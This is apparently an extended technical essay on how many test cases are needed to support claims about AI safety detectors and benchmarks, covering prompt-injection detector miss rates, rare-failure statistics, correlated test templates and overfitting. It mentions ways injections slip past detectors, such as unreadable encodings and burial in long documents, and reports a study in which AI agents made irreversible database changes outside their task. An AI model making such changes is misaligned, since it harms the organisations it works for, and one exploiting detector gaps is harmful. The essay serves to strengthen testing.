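### How the numbers worked out for transcript scanners

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, set target sample sizes in advance and reported how close they came to them. They built scanners, which are language models that read transcripts of an AI agent's work on a benchmark and look for flaws in the benchmark. In some tasks, for instance, the agent was supposed to run a long analysis and read a label from the resulting plot, but the label was already in the plotting script. The scanners looked for four categories of flaw, and human graders decided which transcripts contained one.

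Their appendix on sample size starts with the benchmark rather than the scanner. It asks how many transcripts a reviewer must read, without finding a flaw, to conclude that fewer than 5% contain one. A reviewer who spots every flaw needs 59. A reviewer who spots only some of them needs more, because the chance of finding a flaw in any one transcript is the flaw rate multiplied by the reviewer's recall:

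n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − flaw rate × recall)

Mohl and colleagues assumed 80% recall for human graders and 50% for scanners, which gives about 75 and 120 transcripts. They also assumed that someone checks every reported flaw, so that false alarms don't count. (Their appendix gives 99 and 199 transcripts for a stricter limit of 2.5%, with perfect and 50% recall. Those numbers fit a limit of 3%. At 2.5%, the formula gives 119 and 239.)

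The calculation that gives 75 or 120 takes the scanner's recall as given, so neither figure is the number of cases needed to test a scanner. To estimate recall, Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 transcripts with confirmed flaws in each category, enough to know a recall of 85% to within about 8.5 points. The textbook formula gives a margin of seven points, while the 8.5 points match the distance from 85% down to the lower end of the exact interval. If one transcript in ten contains a flaw, finding 100 flawed ones means reading about 1,000.

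They didn't reach 100 in any category, even though they chose transcripts for review partly based on whether a scanner had flagged them. The table shows the confirmed positives in the test set and the estimated recall of scanners that ran on two models, with 95% intervals.

| Flaw | Confirmed positives | GPT-5.4 scanner | Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answers | 62 | 70% (58–84%) | 42% (33–53%) |
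| Ambiguous answer format | 20 | 25% (13–51%) | 45% (27–70%) |
| Vulnerability to guessing | 19 | 93% (80–100%) | 44% (29–64%) |
| Tool failure | 10 | 74% (42–100%) | 17% (0–46%) |

The recall estimates weight each positive by how many transcripts it represents. The GPT-5.4 scanner flagged 14 of the 20 positives for ambiguous format (70%), but its estimated recall is 25%. Graders had reviewed a much smaller share of the unflagged transcripts than of the flagged ones, so each miss they found represents many similar transcripts that nobody read. A handful of misses can therefore determine the estimate, and 20 positives collected this way may provide less information about recall than 20 drawn at random.

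These results also undermine the planning figure of 120 transcripts. Mohl and colleagues called 50% recall a conservative assumption, but five of the eight estimates in the table are below it. The formula requires 239 transcripts if recall is 25% and 351 if it is 17%.

A perfect score on ten cases leaves a lot of uncertainty about recall, as the guessing scanner's results show. The GPT-5.4 version flagged all ten positives in the development set, which the researchers used to improve the scanners' instructions. The paper lists its recall as 1.00, with a 95% interval from 1.00 to 1.00, but the exact 95% interval for ten out of ten runs from 69% to 100%. On the test set, the scanner caught 18 of 19 positives, for an estimated recall of 93%. That estimate is outside the paper's development-set interval but well inside the exact one. The test set included different benchmarks, so part of the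 drop may be real, but one miss in 19 wouldn't be surprising even if the scanner's recall hadn't changed.

### A thousand prompts per hazard

AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses a large number of test cases per category. It tests chatbots, but it relies on a detector to judge their answers. Version 1.0, described in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), covers 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. It has a practice set and a confidential official set, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. The paper's description of the prompt sets gives no reason for choosing 1,000.

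A sample of 1,000 prompts is enough for most claims about a single hazard. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 2% of the prompts, the sampling error is about 0.9 percentage points either way. The sample is too small to show that a chatbot's true rate meets the standard for the top grade, "Excellent", which requires that no more than 0.1% of answers be violations. A chatbot with no violations in 1,000 prompts could still have a true rate of 0.3%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% at 95% confidence would take 2,995 prompts with no violations. The grade therefore describes the observed rate and doesn't bound the true rate. Even across all 12,000 prompts, a chatbot can earn the grade with 12 violations, but it could have no more than six if the test were to show, at the same confidence, that its true rate is below 0.1%.

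Ghosh and colleagues list three main sources of uncertainty: the choice of prompts, variation in a chatbot's answers to the same prompt, and mistakes by the evaluator, a group of language models that judges each answer. They consider the evaluator's mistakes the largest source. They designed the evaluator to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it flags many harmless ones. They use its two error rates to calculate upper and lower limits on each score, and the range between them can span several grades.

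More prompts would not narrow that band. If the evaluator wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, a chatbot that never gave a harmful one would score about 1%, ten times the limit for "Excellent", whether the test had 1,000 prompts per hazard or 100,000. The other four grades are less affected because they compare each chatbot with a reference score from the same evaluator. Wrong labels can also distort a detector test. If a detector must flag all 299 attack cases to pass, one harmless case mislabelled as an attack is enough to fail a detector that made no mistakes.

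### Minimums on misses

For claims about the attacks a detector misses, the relevant sample size is the number of misses, not the number of positives. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) studied how confident prompt-injection detectors are when they let an attack through. These detectors give each input a probability of being an attack, and the system blocks the input if the probability is above a threshold. Biswas defined a detector's severity as the average of one minus that probability over all missed attacks. A severity close to 1 means that the detector gave the missed attacks, on average, a probability close to 0.

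Severity is averaged only over the attacks that a detector missed, so Biswas withholds it and its interval whenever a detector missed fewer than ten attacks in a set. The miss rate needs no such rule, since every attack in the set counts towards it. But he calculates its interval with a bootstrap, which would give an interval of zero width for a detector with no misses.

The minimum of ten misses is a convention, not the result of a calculation like the one behind 59. Better detectors need larger test sets to reach it. To expect ten misses, a team needs 200 attacks if the detector's miss rate is 5% and 1,000 if it is 1%. One of the sets Biswas used contains 60 attacks, so any detector that catches more than 50 of them gets no severity figure.

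## The case that some failures are too rare for any test set

A team with enough time and money could meet most of the minimums discussed so far. A third view is that no affordable test can support claims about much lower miss rates, such as one in ten thousand. Its proponents argue that below some miss rate, even a test with no failures is almost no evidence, and that the claim has to rest on something else.

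### Rare attacks and rare misses

An attack type can be rare in the real world and still be easy to test. If an organisation receives one injection hidden in a calendar invitation each year, its team can write 59 of them itself instead of waiting 59 years to collect them. These may differ from what real attackers would write, but the rarity of real attacks doesn't limit the size of the test.

A rare miss is harder to deal with. Suppose a detector catches nearly all data-leak injections but misses one in 10,000, and nobody knows what the missed ones have in common. The team can't write them on purpose, so it can only keep testing injections until the detector misses one. At a miss rate of one in a hundred, the team needs 299 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. It needs 2,995 at one in a thousand and 29,956 at one in ten thousand. Writing 29,956 injections at half an hour each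 would take about eight years of full-time work. A program could generate them much faster, but many would probably resemble one another.

Miss rates this low matter when attackers can easily send many attacks. An attacker who sends a million injections would still get about 100 of them past this detector.

### How far a clean result shifts the odds

Kaur makes this argument in detail about tests that look for harmful outputs from AI models. The same arithmetic applies to a detector, with a missed attack in place of a harmful output. The work is a single-author preprint from a security company's research group, and Kaur assumes the failure rates rather than measuring them.

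Kaur compares two hypotheses. Either the system fails at a rate p, which is too high, or it fails at a lower, acceptable rate, r × p. In Kaur's examples r is 0.5, so the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on all 520 prompts reduces the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is the 1.3 mentioned earlier. If they are 0.01% and 0.005%, the odds fall by less than 3%, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 49%.

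To find how many clean trials would multiply the odds of the higher rate by some target τ, such as 0.1, Kaur solves for n:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)], which is roughly −ln τ / (p × (1 − r))

| Purpose of the clean result | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
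| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

False certification happens when the system with the higher failure rate gets a clean result by luck. Its probability is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same quantity that gives the zero-miss bound. This is also the likelihood ratio with r set to zero, so a team that uses the 299 standard is in effect comparing a bad detector with a perfect one. Telling a bad detector from one with half its failure rate takes about twice as many cases for the same ratio.

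The right target depends on what is at stake. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the system seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, Kaur's rule is to release it only after evidence has cut the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100.

Turning the formula around gives a boundary rate for any budget of N trials:

boundary rate ≈ −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

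With 100,000 trials, the boundary for halving the odds is a miss rate of about one in 72,000. If the rate is any lower, even a test of that size with no misses would not halve the odds. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of harm is that rare. The boundary also depends heavily on how much work each trial takes. For a team that writes its attacks by hand and can manage 500 of them, the boundary is about one in 360, which is not an unusual miss rate.

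### When one failure outweighs a clean result

For rare failures, finding one is much more informative than finding none. If exactly one of n trials fails, the likelihood ratio is

(1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹

If the true failure rate is either 0.01% or 0.005%, one failure in 520 trials nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result barely changes them. The two results change the odds by equal factors, in opposite directions, when the higher rate p is about ln(1/r) / (2n × (1 − r)), where n is the number of trials and r is the lower rate divided by the higher. This threshold is 0.13% for 520 trials and r = 0.5. When p is below the threshold, one failure changes the odds more than a clean result does. The threshold is proportional to 1/n, so a larger test makes clean results useful at lower rates.

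Above the crossing point, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. At 1%, Kaur calculates that it carries 1.4 times as much information. Both results favour the safer hypothesis at that rate. A system that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 trials, and one that fails 0.5% of the time two or three times, so a single failure is fewer than expected in either case. A clean result outweighs a failure that favours the riskier hypothesis only between 0.13% and 0.27%.

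### Eight evaluation suites

Kaur also checked whether eight published evaluation suites, ranging from 250 to 2,100 items, are large enough to support the claims developers might base on them. Seven of the eight are large enough to keep false certification below 5% at a failure rate of 1%, but none is at 0.1%. A system that fails 0.1% of the time would show no failures 12% of the time on the largest suite, 59% of the time on AdvBench, and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

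The suites do worse at comparing two models. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% to 59%, depending on the suite. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

These calculations use only the size of each suite, so they don't rank the suites by quality. One of the eight, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless requests and measures how often a model mistakenly refuses them. Another, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit shows what tests of these sizes could establish about an assumed failure rate, but little about what each suite was built to measure.

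### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Software engineers reached the same conclusion decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. To support that claim with 95% confidence, testers would have to run the software for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. This would still take about 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

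Two papers from 1993 developed the argument. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot measure reliability at the levels life-critical software needs. They also concluded that reliability growth models, which project future failures from those testers have already found and fixed, don't remove the need for excessive testing. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that requirements for ultrahigh dependability often lie near or beyond the state of the art. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate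 this way.

Butler and Finelli pointed out that fault-tolerant software also depends on separately written programs failing independently. A team that uses two detectors in sequence may rely on the same assumption. If each detector misses one attack in 100, the pair misses one in 10,000 only when the second is no more likely to miss the attacks that the first missed than any others. Checking this directly takes about 30,000 attacks, because the team needs about 299 that the first detector missed to test the second.

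Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the argument to self-driving cars in 2016. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) summarises the calculation. The fatality rate for human drivers in the United States was about 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. Google had presented 1.4 million miles of road tests to the US Congress, about half a percent of that distance. A fatal failure would also force a redesign, which could make the earlier miles obsolete. Retraining a detector after a miss could likewise make its earlier test results obsolete.

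### Counting evidence from outside the test

The RAND calculation leaves out everything engineers knew about the car before it drove its first mile. Zhao and colleagues propose conservative Bayesian inference, a way to include that knowledge without exaggerating it.

An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, which few engineers could justify. Zhao and colleagues instead ask engineers mainly how confident they are, before road testing, that the car has met a particular safety target. Many complete priors are consistent with that judgement, and the method uses whichever one gives the weakest final conclusion. When a test produces no failures, the worst-case prior is one where a car that met the target only just met it, and a car that missed it has a failure rate just above the limit in the claim.

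In their example, the target is a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the claim is that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. Confidence of 95% in the claim requires odds of 19 to 1. Engineers who are 90% confident that the car meets the target start with odds of 9 to 1, so the road test only has to multiply the odds by about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a fatality. Engineers who are only 10% confident start with odds of 1 to 9, so their test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles without a fatality, considerably more than the RAND figure.

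The same calculation works for a detector. Suppose a team has designed a detector to miss at most one case in 100,000 and wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. If the team was 90% confident before testing that the detector met its design target, it needs 755 test cases with no misses. It needs 5,191 if it was 10% confident, and none if it was already 95% confident.

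That last result shows how much the conclusion can depend on the prior, so the prior needs good evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car. An email agent could similarly have a short rule that blocks every payment to a new account. There are no comparable grounds for being 90% sure that a trained classifier has a miss rate of one in 100,000.

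### Tests that separate good systems from bad ones

A trial doesn't have to be a single prompt. It can be a whole campaign, in which a skilled attacker spends a week looking for a way past the detector. Kaur calls the chance that such a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system q₁, and the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one q₀. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

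Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems (q₁) and 10% of acceptable ones (q₀), one failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. Three failed campaigns divide the odds by more than 700. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to divide the odds by nine if the failure rates were 0.1% for unsafe systems and 0.05% for acceptable ones. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, even five failures divide the odds by less than eight. Estimating how much a failed campaign lowers the odds therefore requires the attacker's success rate against both kinds of system.

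Kaur chose these numbers to illustrate the formula, and a team would have to measure its own. Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. A team could train a copy of its detector without any encoded attacks, confirm that the copy misses them, and ask attackers who don't know about the gap to look for weaknesses. To show at 95% confidence that campaigns succeed at least 90% of the time, the team would need 29 successes in a row. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a system known to be acceptable. An upper bound on q₀ is enough for a cautious calculation, though. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed against them.

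If an expert sends 100 probes, each based on the response to the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial.

Failed campaigns are good evidence that a detector has no weakness like the one in the control. They are much weaker evidence that it doesn't miss one ordinary attack in 10,000 for no discoverable reason, since an attacker might never find a pattern to exploit.

### Testing where misses are likely

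Importance sampling tests more of the cases that are likely to fail, then reweights the results to reflect how often those cases really occur. Suppose 1% of real data-leak injections are buried in long documents, and the detector misses 5% of those but none of the others. Its overall miss rate is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 injections would contain about ten buried ones, and 61% of the time the detector would miss none of them.

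Now suppose half of the team's 1,000 injections are buried in long documents. The team can expect 25 misses. Buried injections are 50 times as common in this test as in reality, so the team weights each miss by 1/50. The 25 misses then count as half a miss in 1,000, which is the correct rate of 0.05%. The standard error is about 0.01 percentage points, and random sampling would need around 51,000 injections to match it.

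The estimate is this precise only if the team is right about where the misses are. The other 500 injections represent 99% of real attacks, so a single miss among them would raise the estimate from 0.05% to about 0.25%. Even if the detector catches all 500, its miss rate on ordinary injections could be as high as 0.6%. The team also needs to know that buried injections make up 1% of real attacks, and few teams have data on that.

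DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes the method for robots and vehicles. Testers first train a statistical model to predict where failures are likely, then draw some scenarios from that region and some from normal operation, in case the model is wrong. In simulations of a car's cruise control and of a drone, this gave tighter upper bounds on the failure rate than random testing. The bounds hold only if the simulator resembles the real system and the testers have described normal operation correctly.

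Language models suit the method well because they assign a probability to every answer they generate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered models' internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled answers from the altered versions, and gave each harmful answer the weight

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

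An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 under the original and one in ten under the altered version counts as one-thousandth of a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that flags harmless answers much less often than the model gives harmful ones. Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of one request. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests, the probability of a harmful answer to one request rose from about one in a million to 19%. If a detector always gives the same verdict on the same input, its failure rate depends only on which attacks it receives, so importance sampling needs a known distribution of attacks.

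Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) construct such a distribution in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, using a mathematical recipe that turns random numbers into prompts. They then estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. If 10% of prompts produce a long response, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those an extreme one, the extreme response has a probability of one in 1,000, but each stage only has to measure a one-in-ten event. They estimated the probability of extreme responses with as few as 200 evaluations and without access to a model's weights. They caution that the results describe their artificial prompts and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

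*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) runs a new model on a representative sample of real conversations. This gives estimates of how often a behaviour would occur in real use, but Eshra and colleagues point out that the estimates lose precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A trained detector's scores show how close it came to missing each attack, so a team can estimate the miss rate even when the detector misses nothing in the test set. Suppose a detector flags any input that scores 50 or more, and it flags all of 1,000 attacks. Of these, 100 score below 80, ten score below 70 and one scores below 60. The number falls tenfold with each ten-point drop in score, so if the pattern continues, one attack in 10,000 will score below 50 and get through.

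Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to predict harmful answers from language models. For each request, they measured the probability p that the model would give a particular harmful answer and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores should lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of requests with higher scores. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

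When 900 requests were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. The forecasts extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, and always to more requests of the same kind.

Angell and colleagues also found that such forecasts worked, using their own estimates of harm, but their test was easier. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into two parts and used the smaller part, which was less than half the size of the larger, to predict results for the larger. Rewordings of the same request could appear in both parts.

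In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts from a public collection, all marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of more than 60. They trace such errors to the method's assumptions that the highest scores stay close to a straight line well beyond the test data, and that the test includes the kinds of input that will produce the highest scores in deployment.

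A detector can easily violate the second assumption. Suppose one attack in 5,000 uses an encoding that the detector can't read, and the detector misses all of them. The true miss rate in the example above would then be three in 10,000, three times the forecast. A test of 1,000 attacks would have an 82% chance of containing no encoded attacks, and the scores of the other attacks wouldn't reveal the problem.

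No forecasting method can recover information missing from the test data, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. They train it so that its highest scores on a large set of inputs follow the line fitted to scores from a small set. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. The training needs a large set of inputs that includes the rare kinds, and the model may learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

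## Whether cases count separately: shared templates, repeated runs and single fixes

Every minimum given so far, from 59 cases to 29,956, assumes independent cases, but many test sets contain far fewer independent cases than their size suggests. A team may write one good injection and have a language model reword it nine times, or run the same attack repeatedly. It may also read the attacks its detector missed and change the detector until it catches them. Each of these practices makes the test results look like stronger evidence than they are.

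Some collections consist largely of copies. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of the prompts in AdvBench were nearly identical to another prompt in the set. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) examined SecretBench, a collection for testing detectors of passwords and keys left in program code. Removing exact copies reduced it from 97,479 samples to 36,793, of which 8,472 were near duplicates of other samples.

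### Cases from the same template

A template family is a group of test cases made from one pattern, source or attack idea. Ten rewordings of an instruction to forward the latest invoices are one family, and a detector that catches one of them will often catch the others.

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ (rho), measures how similar the results within a family are. At ρ = 0, knowing that the detector caught one member says nothing more about the others. At ρ = 1, it catches either the whole family or none of it. With m cases in each family, correlation multiplies the variance of the measured recall by the design effect:

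design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective number of cases is the actual number divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent cases that would provide as much information as the actual cases.

Suppose a team tests fifty data-leak injections, ten from each of five templates, and ρ is 0.74. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so the fifty injections carry about as much information as 50 / 7.66 ≈ 6.5 independent ones. Even a weak correlation matters in large families. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per family and a ρ of 0.1, the effective number of prompts is 29% of the actual number.

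Writing more variants of the same five templates hardly helps. The variants of one template count as at most 1/ρ independent cases, which is 1.35 here, so all five templates together count as at most 6.8. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same ceiling for human ratings of AI answers. The number of ratings needed grows without limit as the target number of effective ratings approaches 1/ρ.

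### A bound for correlated cases

If the detector flags all fifty injections, Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size of 6.5 into the formula for the zero-miss bound, which would give an upper limit of 37% on the miss rate. The exact method requires a whole number of independent trials. The design effect also describes only the variance of a score, while the bound depends on the chance of a perfect score.

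A beta-binomial model calculates that chance directly. It gives every family its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 100%. The average of the curve is the overall miss rate μ, and ρ determines how much families differ. Within a family, cases are independent. The chance that the detector catches all m cases in one family is then

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

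with a = μ × (1/ρ − 1) and b = (1 − μ) × (1/ρ − 1). For five families, the team raises this to the power 5, sets the result to 0.05 and solves for μ.

If a detector catches all fifty injections, ten from each of five templates, the 95% upper limit on its average miss rate is 29%. At that rate, it would catch all ten of a set of independent attacks only 3% of the time. It would catch all ten attacks from one template 55% of the time, because it catches either nearly all or nearly none of the attacks from most templates. It would catch all fifty injections 5% of the time.

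| Cases, all flagged | Templates | ρ | Effective number of cases | Upper bound on the miss rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | – | 50 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.035 | 38 | 6.7% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.74 | 6.5 | 29% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.74 | 6.6 | 26% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.74 | 13 | 15% |

With fifty cases on five templates, the bound is 29%. Doubling the number of variants lowers it to 26%, while doubling the number of templates lowers it to 15%. The shortcut's 37% is too pessimistic in this example, but it is much closer to 29% than the 5.8% obtained by ignoring templates. Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound for the nominal number of cases alongside a bound that models the correlation.

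The model requires a value for ρ, which the team can't estimate from a perfect score. Such a score contains no variation, so it can't show whether misses cluster in families. The team has to use results that include misses, such as those of an earlier version of the detector.

### How large the effect is on real benchmarks

The value 0.74 comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), which used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer each problem 64 times, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and scored each problem on 16 of its answers. Every set had the same mix of difficulty, and only the number of templates changed.

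| Templates | Problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary intervals stayed about 13.5 points wide because their formula uses only the number of problems. With ten templates, they missed the true score about half the time. Qiu could largely correct them by multiplying their width by the square root of the design effect, with ρ estimated from other questions. Resampling whole templates from the test set itself worked less well, because the test set had too few templates to estimate reliably how much templates differ. With ten templates, the resampled intervals contained the true score 85% of the time.

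The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Across 129 coding systems, the median ρ for tasks from the same project was 0.034. A score from 40 tasks, 20 from each of two projects, was about as precise as a score from 26 randomly chosen tasks. After Qiu adjusted for task difficulty, the median ρ fell to 0.012.

The difference makes sense because two variants of a mathematics template are the same problem with different names and numbers, while two tasks from one software project can involve unrelated bugs. Machine-made rewordings of an attack are probably more like the mathematics problems, and attacks that share only an author or a target may be more like the programming tasks. This is a guess, since both benchmarks measure what models can do and neither gives a value of ρ for attacks on a detector.

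Even a value of ρ measured on attacks may not hold for another detector. On SWE-bench, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of systems. A rule that searches for one phrase will give the same result on every rewording that keeps the phrase, whereas a language model acting as a judge may not. Qiu recommends estimating ρ from several problems from each of at least 15 sources, and used 160 problems on GSM-Symbolic. For a team that writes its attacks by hand, that is more work than writing the 59 independent cases it was trying to avoid, so measuring ρ is worthwhile mainly when the team can reuse old results.

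### More runs of the same case

Running a test case again is different from adding a new one. If the detector always gives the same verdict on the same input, a second run adds no information. If the detector is a language model whose verdicts vary, more runs show how reliably it catches that attack.

Suppose a team runs each of five injections through a judge twenty times, and the judge flags them every time. The hundred verdicts put an upper bound of about 3% on the judge's average miss rate for those five injections. But the team has still tested only five injections from the category, and the judge could miss up to 45% of the others.

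Reports don't always make clear whether they counted prompts or responses. Kaur discusses a test in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which used 328 harmful prompts and sampled five responses to each. According to the card, four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Four in 328 gives a rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled, so readers can't calculate the rate per response. A claim about deployment would need that rate, because users receive responses.

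Repeated runs matter most when failures occur by chance. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how often AI agents damage a company's database while doing office tasks. In one task, the agent should stop until a review board approves a change. Khurdi tested nine models on 20 tasks, usually running each model 8 or 16 times per task, for a total of 2,128 runs. Each run started from a fresh copy of the database, and a program compared the copy before and after the run to find irreversible changes outside the task.

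No model did damage on every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 of 16 runs. In the main set of results, 13 pairs of model and task produced damage at least once in eight runs, but a single run of one of these pairs missed the damage 80% of the time on average. The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

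The 80% applies to this set of tasks and isn't a general rate, because Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would occur on some runs and not on others. A second set of models, which Khurdi held out while developing the test, gave 57.5%, but from only five pairs, when the study's plan required eight. But the 80% is too low as an estimate for all pairs that can produce damage, because the calculation left out damage too rare to appear in eight runs.

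The second set of models produced 42 damaging runs, but these came from five pairs. Khurdi therefore uses them to claim only that fewer than 45% of damage-producing pairs fail every time, which is the zero-miss bound for five cases. Over a wider group of 100 pairs, Khurdi estimates a correlation of 0.21 between runs of the same pair. At that correlation, sixteen runs of one pair give about as much information on the overall damage rate as one run of each of four different pairs.

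Testing a detector of such damage requires both repeated runs and different tasks. Each damaging session is a positive case. At a rate of 5 in 32, collecting 59 of them would take about 378 runs, but all 59 would come from one task and form a single family.

### One rule that fixes ten misses

Suppose a category contains ten attacks and the detector misses all of them. A developer notices that each contains the phrase "priority system update" and adds a rule that flags any text with this phrase. On the next run, the detector catches all ten.

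A perfect score on ten cases normally bounds the miss rate at 26%. In this test, however, all ten attacks contain the phrase that the rule flags, so the detector was certain to score perfectly whatever its recall on other attacks. The table assumes that 5% of real attacks in the category contain the phrase.

| Recall on attacks without the phrase | Recall on the whole category | Chance of 10 of 10 on new, independent attacks | Chance of 10 of 10 on the old attacks |
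|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | almost 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 37% | 100% |

The detector was certain to get this score whether its recall was 5% or 90.5%, so the zero-miss bound no longer applies. The second run confirms that the developer wrote the rule correctly, and the ten attacks are worth keeping to check that later changes don't break it. But any claim about recall in this category needs new attacks.

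Less obvious fixes can have the same effect. If the developer adds the ten missed attacks to a classifier's training data, or shows them to a judge as examples, the detector may learn to recognise the phrase instead of the attack. A perfect score on the same ten attacks is then likely but not certain, and its probability is unknown.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports a similar drop in an open-source tool for detecting prompt injections. One of the tool's detectors, which looks for sudden changes in writing style, had a perfect F1 score (a measure combining precision and recall) of 1.000 on a synthetic test set that Munirathinam had built. On 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained reworded injections, it caught none of the 30. The detector and two other methods together caught 22. These figures come from the tool's own developer. A language model produced the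 new documents from templates, so the 30 injections probably provide less evidence than 30 independent ones would, but this hardly matters for a drop this large.

### Tuning on the same test set

Most teams make many small changes instead of one decisive fix, and keep the versions that score best. Suppose a detector has 80% recall and the team tries twenty changes, none of which changes its recall on new attacks. Each version has an 11% chance of catching all ten cases in a ten-case test. If the versions' results were independent, there would be a 90% chance that at least one of the twenty caught all ten.

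*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) is one of the classic papers on this problem. It warns that reusing a test set adaptively, so that earlier results influence what the analyst tries next, can easily lead to overfitting to the test set itself. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for the number of cases needed. To measure T versions to within a margin ε, with a total chance of error δ, a team needs

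n ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

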